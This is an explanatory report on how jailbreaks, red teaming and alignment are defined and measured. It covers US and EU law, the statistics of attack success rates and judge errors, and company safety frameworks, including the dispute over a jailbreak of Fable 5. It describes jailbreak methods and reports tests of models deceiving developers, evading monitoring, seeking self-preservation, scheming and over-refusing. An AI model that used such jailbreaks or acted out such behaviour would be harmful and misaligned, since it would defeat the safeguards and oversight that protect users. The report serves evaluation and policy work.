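California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", but not "jailbreak", "red teaming" or "alignment". It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators, but it does not prescribe a test. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

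A company's own wording can therefore become binding. If a company promises in its framework that an outside firm will attack each new model for two weeks, it breaks the law by skipping the exercise. A company that writes only "we red-team our models" might comply with an afternoon of testing. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement this vague can still be true.

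One kind of incident in SB 53 comes close to a legal test for misalignment. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count. Like the US agencies' definition of a control incident, this definition depends on what the model does.

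New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, which requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

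The EU requires adversarial testing but lets providers work out much of the detail. The two states mainly require a company to disclose its approach and follow it, so a developer that accurately disclosed and followed a weak framework would face more legal trouble in the EU than in California.

### Should the law define the words?

Legislators have good reasons to leave attack terms open. NIST replaced its definition of "jailbreak" after 14 months, and a statute that had copied the 2024 wording would have preserved a mistake that NIST had corrected. Changing a law is slower. The Omnibus took almost eight months from the Commission's proposal to signature, even though negotiators were rushing to meet the August deadline. One of its amendments fixed the original Act's definition of "safety component", which legislators had found too unclear to apply. A fixed list of attacks could also encourage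 providers to prepare for those attacks and neglect others.

Providers can end up setting their own tests, because the Code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as best. In many places the Code expects "state of the art" work, which has to go beyond best practice, but the providers employ many of the people who know what the state of the art is. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, complains that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. That capacity was small when enforcement began, with 36 staff in the evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

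Vague duties can be hard to enforce, because a provider facing a fine could argue that its reading of "adversarial testing" was reasonable. A cautious provider might also pay for tests that nobody requires because it can't tell what the duty covers.

The argument about keeping pace is convincing for attack methods, which change quickly, but much weaker for the other parts of a test. Rules about who does the testing, how long they have, who judges the results and what the provider must report will not go out of date when a new jailbreak appears. The Code already sets rules for several of these, though it leaves "jailbreaking" undefined. Its larger gap is in what the public can see. Providers must send the full report to the AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A hospital that wanted to know how long the testers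 had, or what they counted as a success, might have to ask the provider.

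## Can jailbreak success rates from different sources be compared?

Suppose the two companies bidding for the hospital's contract disclose attack success rates of 4 per cent and 25 per cent. Both figures could come from the same test of the same model, if one company divided by attempts and the other by requests. The hospital therefore can't conclude from the figures alone that the company with the lower rate has the safer chatbot.

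Research papers usually divide by requests. In the standard formula, which Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakEval*, set out, a tester runs the attack on every request in a list and a judge marks each result 1 or 0:

attack success rate = requests marked 1 ÷ all requests

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because this formula counts the attacker's goals rather than the attacks. An attacker who fails 99 times and then succeeds scores the same as one who succeeds on the first attempt.

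Anyone who calculates the rate has to make at least five choices:

- which harmful requests to send
- how many attempts to make at each request, and whether one success is enough
- who or what judges the answers
- how to set up the model, including its system prompt, its filters and its "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into its answers
- what counts as harm, for instance whether a willing but useless answer does

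### Two conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, start with an analogy from medicine. In an imaginary trial, 65 per cent of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40 per cent on the standard treatment. These percentages describe the people in the trial and are only evidence for the claim that the drug is better for patients in general. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the standard treatment, nobody would accept that claim, however many patients took part.

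Statisticians call the quantity that a study tries to learn the estimand, and the number it produces the estimate. An attack success rate is an estimate. Its estimand is the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. To say exactly which probability that is, a tester needs what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model, with three parts:

- **Success criterion (*s*):** a rule that gives the correct verdict on any answer.
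- **Goal distribution (*D*):** the whole population of harmful requests that the tester cares about, with how common each one is.
- **Conditions (*C*):** the attacker's resources, access and knowledge.

Testers rarely have the criterion *s* or the whole population *D*, so they use a judge in place of *s* and a list of perhaps 100 requests in place of *D*.

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first, "conceptual coherence", requires that the estimands (the quantities the rates are meant to measure) be worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, are not. The second, "measurement validity", requires each rate to measure its own estimand accurately. Confidence intervals don't replace either condition, because they show how much a result might vary by chance, not whether the tester measured the right thing.

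A precise definition isn't enough either. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts an answer as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone could apply that rule identically, but the result wouldn't measure safety.

### One attempt or a hundred

Say that every attempt at a request has a 2 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. A tester who makes one attempt per request will measure a rate of about 2 per cent. If the tester makes 100 attempts and counts the request as a success when any of them works, the expected rate is

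1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87 per cent.

Both tests use the same model and the same attack, and both figures are correct. They differ because one is the success rate for an attacker who tries once and the other is for an attacker who keeps trying.

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. The paper reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new method, Generation Exploitation, and 31 per cent for an older one, GCG, against the same version of Meta's Llama 2. Huang's team generated one answer per request for GCG. For their own method, they generated eight answers under each of 49 model settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one for the judge. With 392 attempts, a request that works only 1 per cent of the time will produce at least one success about 98 per cent of the time. The new method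 may well be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment with 100 requests and 49 answers to each at every setting. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose much more. Extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and a small chance can be enough over 49 tries. The smaller model's single-answer rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the way of counting doesn't explain everything.

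Their last experiment on this point used unaltered prompts, so it involved no jailbreak as Wei and colleagues define one. They put 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, by Junjie Chu and colleagues, had found that 31 per cent of the same requests succeeded when asked once. The best jailbreak in that comparison reached 88 per cent with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60. The two teams used different judges, so the 83 and 88 per cent figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a claim that a jailbreak works because it succeeded once in 50 tries needs to be checked against how often plain repetition succeeds.

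The 87 per cent calculation is weak because it gives every request the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 2 requests in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. One attempt at each request gives a success rate of 2 per cent, and so do 100 attempts at each. Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-100 rate therefore requires the results for each request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adds that the formula may not hold for attacks that learn from each refusal, because their attempts aren't independent.

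The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model. When the first method could use up to 25 answers per request and the second only one, the first scored 64 per cent and the second 32. When both could use up to five, the first scored 16 per cent and the second 66. The change also reduced the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

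In another test by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama 2 refused all 50 harmful requests when asked each one once, without a jailbreak. When it answered each request 100 times, their strictest judge rated at least one answer a success for half of the requests. A company could truthfully report a success rate of 0 per cent or 50 per cent. The study was small and covered three small models, and they claim no statistical significance for any of the differences.

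### Requests that aren't harmful

A rate can also fail the validity condition because of the requests used to measure it. Chu's 160 requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. A model that answers these isn't obviously unsafe. In some categories, 80 to 94 per cent of the requests succeeded without an attack.

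Chu's team reported success rates above 80 per cent against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, and took this as evidence that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly allowed. Several were questions about whether the model could produce campaign material, rather than instructions to produce it.

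Repeated requests in a test set also distort success rates. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular list, ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model with that one weakness would lose points 24 times.

Success rates are even harder to compare across kinds of harm. If jailbreaks succeed 60 per cent of the time for adult content and 20 per cent for hate speech, the requests for adult content may have been milder. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. The comparison would be fair if both sets of requests were drawn from what people really ask, but it would then describe ordinary use, not how well the model resists a determined attacker.

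### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Imagine 1,000 answers, of which 100 are truly harmful. Two judges read all of them.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful answers it catches | 90% | 70% |
| Share of harmless answers it wrongly flags | 20% | 2% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 180 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Measured success rate | 27% | 8.8% |

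The true rate is 10 per cent in both columns. Two thirds of the successes the lenient judge counts are false alarms, because harmless answers are much more common than harmful ones. The strict judge's rate is close to the true rate partly by luck, since the 30 harmful answers it misses roughly offset its 18 false alarms. On a model whose true rate was 50 per cent, the same judge would measure only 36 per cent.

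Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If *a* is the true rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then on average

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Anyone who knows *t* and *f* can run this backwards:

*a* = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*).

Success rates from different judges can be comparable if someone has measured each judge's mistakes. The corrected rate is (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate). For the lenient judge, this is (0.27 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), and for the strict one, (0.088 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02). Both equal 10 per cent.

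Comparison is difficult because *t* and *f* change with the model and the attack. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two models have the same true jailbreak success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each model, so the measured rates are 46 per cent and 60 per cent. A buyer comparing these rates would wrongly conclude that the first model was safer.

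Real judges do make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often misclassified safe responses from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, because the model had an unusual way of responding safely. The judges rarely made this error with other models. In the same researchers' results, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku model and 40 per cent for its Sonnet model. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet, so changing the judge changed which model looked safer.

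False alarms also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge which wrongly flags 1 per cent of failed attempts as successful, independently each time, will report at least one success for about 39.5 per cent of requests after 50 attempts at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

### How good are the judges?

Ran and colleagues reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found no agreed way to decide whether an attempt had succeeded. Researchers read the answers themselves, searched them for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", asked a chatbot to judge them or used a program trained to classify text. Even those who searched for phrases used different lists. Some reused a crude list from a famous earlier paper to make their results comparable, which is a reasonable aim but repeats that paper's mistakes.

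The same team ran 21 automated judges on 50 jailbreak attempts that people had labelled. The judges' accuracy ranged from 38 to 90 per cent, and the least accurate one labelled every attempt a failure. Several judges were less accurate than labelling every attempt a success, which would have been right 62 per cent of the time.

Souly and colleagues showed how much this had inflated published results. Researchers had claimed that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43 per cent of the time, and had printed the start of an answer that looked like bomb instructions. When Souly's team tried to reproduce the result, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They used the term "empty jailbreaks" for cases where the model doesn't refuse but the attacker gets nothing useful. They also found that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make it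 less capable.

Their judge, StrongREJECT, therefore scores usefulness as well as willingness. It records whether the model refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Souly and colleagues compared nine automated judges with people's ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than people did, while the StrongREJECT judge scored them 0.01 higher. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks was also closer to the reverse of people's ranking than to the ranking itself. The models in that experiment are now old, but researchers still use both kinds of judge.

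Phrase searches still gave misleading results for translated requests in October 2026. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, translated requests had a 96.0 per cent success rate by phrase search, the highest of eight attacks. The rate was 2.7 per cent, the lowest of the eight, according to a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The team looked at 50 of the answers and found that 31 were just the request translated back into English.

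Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether better judges have solved the problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, correctly classified 92.3 per cent of the answers in one set and wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of the failed jailbreaks as successes. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for *A Coin Flip for Safety* and found that four judges did little better than chance.

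Both studies tested HarmBench's judge. Its accuracy was 88.3 per cent on one of Mu's sets. In the other study, its accuracy was between 45 and 58 per cent on two models' answers to plain requests, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the teams chose the answers. Schwinn's team labelled only those that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. Their result applies to hard cases and doesn't mean that judges get half of all answers wrong. But hard cases matter a lot when an attack makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first one that a judge accepts. In one of the team's comparisons, the attack with the highest measured rate fell to last place after they corrected for false alarms.

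Some of Mu's figures also look better than they are. In the second set, people had labelled only 73 of 330 answers as successes, so a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been right 78 per cent of the time. One of the six judges was right 85.5 per cent of the time on that set, but about a third of the answers it labelled as successes were failures. The team that built JADES had also created one of the two sets, although JADES came first on both.

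Adding more judges doesn't reliably help. Ran and colleagues assembled a panel that was less accurate than its best member, and Schwinn's team found that for some kinds of request, judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Does the same prompt work twice?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, wrote in May that a jailbreak prompt they had created with a published attack worked in only 5 of 10 tries, although the attack had a reported success rate of 80 per cent.

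This doesn't refute the published 80 per cent, which was for a commercial model with guardrails, while the ten tries were on an open one. The two figures also measure different things. An attack's success rate is usually the share of requests for which it finds something that works, whereas the team was testing how reliably one prompt keeps working. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten. The first figure matters more for a criminal who needs an answer only once.

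Monteuuis and colleagues ran four attacks on five open-weight models and counted a prompt as successful only if it passed the judge ten times in a row. Requiring ten passes instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in every combination they tried. One attack's rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same.

The fall disappeared when the researchers removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts, so they attribute it to the judge's inconsistency. At the highest randomness setting they tested for the judge, one attack's success rate over ten passes fell from 86 to 32 per cent. Yet papers seldom report this setting. The study's estimates of how much results vary between runs are rough because they rest on only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves a rate by 10 points.

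Testers can't always remove randomness from a commercial model. Monteuuis and colleagues asked two Anthropic models 20 harmless questions, ten times each, with the temperature set to zero, which many people assume guarantees identical answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were identical 98.5 per cent of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's were identical only 58.5 per cent of the time.

*SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), makes the related point that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different weaknesses. If a company fixed one of these weaknesses, its jailbreak success rate might barely change.

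### Different definitions or plain mistakes?

Nguyen and colleagues caution that when two judges disagree, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may be applying different definitions correctly. Suppose a model agrees to explain how to make a poison and then gives a recipe that couldn't work. Schwinn's team told its labellers to count such an answer as harmful, since the model was willing to help. Souly's team was looking for help that an attacker could use, so its judge would give a vague recipe a low score, though it might still give a detailed and convincing fake a high one.

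Some of what Schwinn and colleagues count as judges' errors may therefore be disagreement about what is harmful. Mu made a similar choice by counting partial successes as successes when comparing the judges. Excluding them would produce different accuracy figures from the same labels.

One way to tell a judge's mistakes from problems with the definition is to give several people the same written definition and the same answers. If the people agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge has made a mistake. If they disagree until somebody rewrites the definition, the definition was the problem. Three people labelled each answer in one of Mu's sets and agreed well but not perfectly, so even the human labels reflect some mistakes and some problems with the definition.

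A tester can reduce mistakes with a better judge or correct for them with the formula above, but no formula can determine whether a useless recipe counts as harm. Testers have to decide that themselves, and may need to decide differently for different harms. Nguyen and colleagues observe that instructions may need to be correct to hurt anyone, while harassment can do harm simply by existing.

### Comparisons that survive

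Comparisons are safest when a single tester puts the same requests to several models, with the same number of attempts, the same judge and equivalent settings. Chouldechova and colleagues would still want people to check a sample of each model's answers, in case the judge misreads one model's answers more often than another's. The same check makes sense when testing one model before and after adding a safeguard. Schwinn and colleagues mention a defence that trains a model to respond to dangerous requests with gibberish, and a judge might mistake this for compliance.

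Comparisons don't always require identical procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a fair test needs one definition but different procedures for English and French.

Rankings are sometimes more stable than the rates themselves. Monteuuis and colleagues' ranking of attacks stayed the same when they required more repeats, and Vicuna had the highest overall rate under all three judges used by Nguyen and colleagues. But their ranking of attacks changed with the judge, so one judge's ranking is weak evidence of what another's would be.

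A large difference between two models' measured jailbreak rates can show which is easier to jailbreak, even if the judge scoring the answers is inaccurate. Consider a test in which both models get the same requests and the same number of attempts, and the judge catches between 70 and 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags at most 20 per cent of harmless ones. A measured rate of 27 per cent could then mean a true rate anywhere from 10 to 39 per cent, while a measured rate of 80 per cent would mean a true rate of at least 86 per cent. The model with the higher rate is therefore easier to jailbreak in that test. If the measured rates were 27 and 20 per cent, it would be impossible to tell which model was easier to jailbreak.

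Red teaming can prove that a failure is possible with a single harmful answer that an expert has confirmed. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism because it doesn't claim to measure how common the failure is.

Most of these experiments used small open-weight models, partly because companies' terms of service restrict attacks on commercial ones. The arithmetic applies to any model, but the effects may be much larger or smaller for the leading commercial systems of late 2026. The two suppliers' published rates are a poor guide for the hospital unless the suppliers also publish the requests, the number of attempts, the settings and the judge's error rates. The hospital would learn more by paying one tester to attack both chatbots in the same way and asking a pharmacist to read a sample of the answers.

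## What do AI companies mean by these words, and can outsiders check?

AI companies publish two main kinds of document about the dangers of their models. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangers the company watches for and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. A system card describes one model and the tests the company ran on it. If the hospital's suppliers built their chatbots on a large AI company's model, the system card may be the only account of the model's testing that the hospital can read.

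### How the companies use the words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Like NIST's definition, this leaves out retraining. It is unclear whether a plain request could count as "unusual". The company doesn't try to prevent tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, because it publishes those prompts.

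Anthropic uses "red teaming" in two senses. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red teaming the model before its launch in June 2026. In that statement, the term means attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic also lists red teaming, alongside hacking and penetration testing, among the activities Fable 5 should block, and there it means a simulated attack on somebody's network.

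Anthropic rates a model's "alignment risk". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, records that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, puts the risk at low, one step worse. The newer model doesn't necessarily have worse aims, since a more capable model with the same aims could do more damage.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, went through the next one in November. The card's alignment chapter covers cheating during training, behaviour on impossible tasks, escapes from sealed test environments, honesty and the ability to evade monitoring (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that the risk was still low, but he thought such ratings ultimately rest on "vibes". He wanted to know what test result would have moved the model into the next category of biological risk.

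OpenAI defines a jailbreak in terms of training, describing its jailbreak tests as adversarial prompts "meant to circumvent model safety training" and produce harmful content. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it mentions both internal and external jailbreak testing. OpenAI also runs an alignment evaluation that can stop its own staff from using a new model. It distinguishes harm caused by misuse of a model from harm caused by misalignment.

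Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework treats misalignment as a danger that a model will interfere with people's ability to direct it, change it or switch it off. Meta's February 2025 framework instead set its thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. The documentation for Meta's Prompt Guard filter defines jailbreaks as malicious instructions designed to override a model's built-in safety features.

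Microsoft's earlier account of red teaming described attacks on whole products. The company has since involved more outsiders. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced its External Red Team Alliance in July. The alliance works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

| Company and date | Word | How the company uses it | What that wording leaves open |
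|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Jailbreak | Unusual prompting that bypasses safeguards | Whether a plain request can qualify |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Red teaming | Thousands of hours of attacks on Fable 5's safeguards | How much of that time each group of testers spent |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alignment | A rating of "alignment risk" | How much of the rating reflects aims and how much reflects ability |
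| OpenAI, undated | Jailbreak | Prompts meant to get round safety training | Whether getting past a separate filter counts |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Red teaming | Jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders | How much effort the testers made |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Alignment | An evaluation that can block internal use | What result counts as a pass |
| Google DeepMind, May 2025 | Red teaming | Automated attacks on Gemini, including planted instructions | How the attacks compare with a skilled person's |
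| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Alignment | Misalignment as interference with human control | Whether ordinary mistakes count |
| Meta, 2024 | Jailbreak | Malicious instructions designed to override built-in safety | Whether a user who means no harm can jailbreak a model |
| Meta, April 2025 | Red teaming | Recurring exercises with adversarial prompts | How long the exercises lasted |
| Microsoft (Siva Kumar), July 2026 | Red teaming | Attacks on products, with help from outside partners | What access the partners have |

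### Universal jailbreaks

Companies often report that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests, but the threshold varies.

In its June statement, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days later, refers to "an entire class of harmful behaviors", which sounds stricter. The later document distinguishes universal jailbreaks from two lesser kinds. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. A minor jailbreak unblocks only what Anthropic calls the safety margin, meaning probably harmless requests that the company's filters block as a precaution.

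Bounty programmes, which pay people who find jailbreaks, have defined success by the number of questions answered. In February 2025 Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first person to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons with one universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to do so with any combination of techniques. Later that year OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions, each in a fresh chat. A technique that got answers to nine of OpenAI's ten questions would not have won the main prize, even though most people would find it alarming. One that got answers to all ten might be useless for hacking, in which case it would not be universal in the sense of Anthropic's June statement.

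Even with a numerical threshold, someone has to decide how many tries to allow. If a technique has a 90 per cent chance of working on each of ten questions, independently, it will work on all ten at the first try about 35 per cent of the time. With a second try at each question, the chance of success on all ten rises to about 90 per cent. In Anthropic's contest, four people got through all eight questions. The company judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline.

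Government testers have also measured how long jailbreaks take to find. The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in 2023, has studied more than 30 advanced systems. By the end of 2025, its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they had tested. One took about ten minutes to find, while another, in a model released six months later, took more than seven hours. These times depend on the testers' skill, but they are more informative than saying only whether a model has been jailbroken, because they show how much harder the attack has become.

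### The dispute over Fable 5

A disagreement about what counts as a serious jailbreak took Anthropic's Fable 5, one of the world's leading models, off the market in June 2026. Anthropic had released it on 9 June. An AI hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

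On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. If so, it was close to a plain request, which Wei and colleagues' research definition would not count as a jailbreak.

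Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and argued that this was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company was still saying nobody had found a universal one. Both statements can be true, but neither addresses the government's concern, because a narrow jailbreak could still be dangerous if the one thing it unblocks is harmful enough.

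Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming requests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) correctly applies the 99 per cent figure to that technique alone. The government lifted its controls on 30 June. These details come from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the finding was minor. It also reports that US government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

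After the dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Four things determine the score:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

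A jailbreak that scores zero on the first of these is CJS-0, regardless of anything else. The Amazon finding would apparently be CJS-0, since other models could do the same work without being jailbroken.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to estimate how much danger a jailbreak adds, but the score can fall when someone else releases a more capable model, even if the safeguards haven't improved. Readers therefore need to know the date of a score.

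### Two claims from the same week

Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1 in its September system card. That month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone choosing between the two companies' models would need to answer several questions before comparing these claims.

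Anthropic's claim is about the worst jailbreak anyone has found, while OpenAI's is about how often a model refuses. Astra would fail to refuse 85 out of 1,000 requests. Those 85 answers might all be harmless, or one might be disastrous. A model that refused only half the requests could still have no critical jailbreak.

**Which safeguards were on?** Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic's claim about Fable depends heavily on Fable's filters. OpenAI says Astra improved because of new training of the model, and describes filters as an additional layer. If Astra's 91.5 per cent was measured without the filters, the public product may block more than that.

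**Which requests did the testers send?** Fable's filters are designed to block many harmless requests, and they allow some security work that another company might forbid. If OpenAI included old attacks that had already worked on Sol, Sol would look worse than it would against new ones. The results would also depend on whether Astra's training had included similar prompts.

A finding of "no evidence" means little after an afternoon of testing but a good deal after months of work by experts. A refusal rate also depends on whether the attacker could try again after a refusal.

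**Who judged the answers, and by what rule?** OpenAI's figure counts refusals. Anthropic's severity scale gives less weight to answers the attacker could have got elsewhere. If a jailbroken model explained a flaw that every scanner already finds, the answer would lower OpenAI's refusal rate but score CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

Even with answers to all five questions, a reader couldn't convert one claim into the other. Somebody would have to grade Astra's 85 answers for severity, or send OpenAI's requests to Fable 5.1. The improvement from Sol to Astra is easier to interpret because one company tested both models with its own set of requests. The share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41 per cent for Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra.

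The word "critical" also has two meanings. Anthropic's card uses it for the severity of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's framework uses "Critical" for a model's own ability to do harm. A blog post of 5 September, *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), complained that OpenAI had rated its model Critical for hacking while Anthropic put a comparably powerful model, released the same week, in a lower risk category of its own framework. The post concluded that each company uses its own measure. Someone who read only the headlines might wrongly think that OpenAI had admitted to a critical jailbreak.

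### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its results that August. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other API access and relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interrupted the tests.

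Anthropic and OpenAI both called this an alignment evaluation, but they looked for different things. Anthropic studied whether models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse, or behaved in ways that could undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether models resisted jailbreaks, put the developer's instructions above the user's, or schemed, and how often they invented facts. Inventing facts is a problem of alignment in the industry sense, while undermining oversight is closer to the fear of losing control of AI.

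Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users who wanted to do harm. OpenAI found that the two Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In OpenAI's test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, so they made fewer false statements but were less useful. Whether this is better alignment depends on what the developer wanted, as with the medicines chatbot that learned to say "I don't know".

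Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes deliberate bias less likely. But the tests weren't neutral, because each company had developed its methods on its own models and knew those models far better. The companies also didn't run the same tests, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking. Because the outer safeguards were relaxed, the results are weak evidence of what a customer would have met in ChatGPT or the Claude app, or of which company's products were safer. The exercise is good evidence that a competitor with access can find problems, though all six models tested are now old.

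### What the British test measured

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the newest model's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

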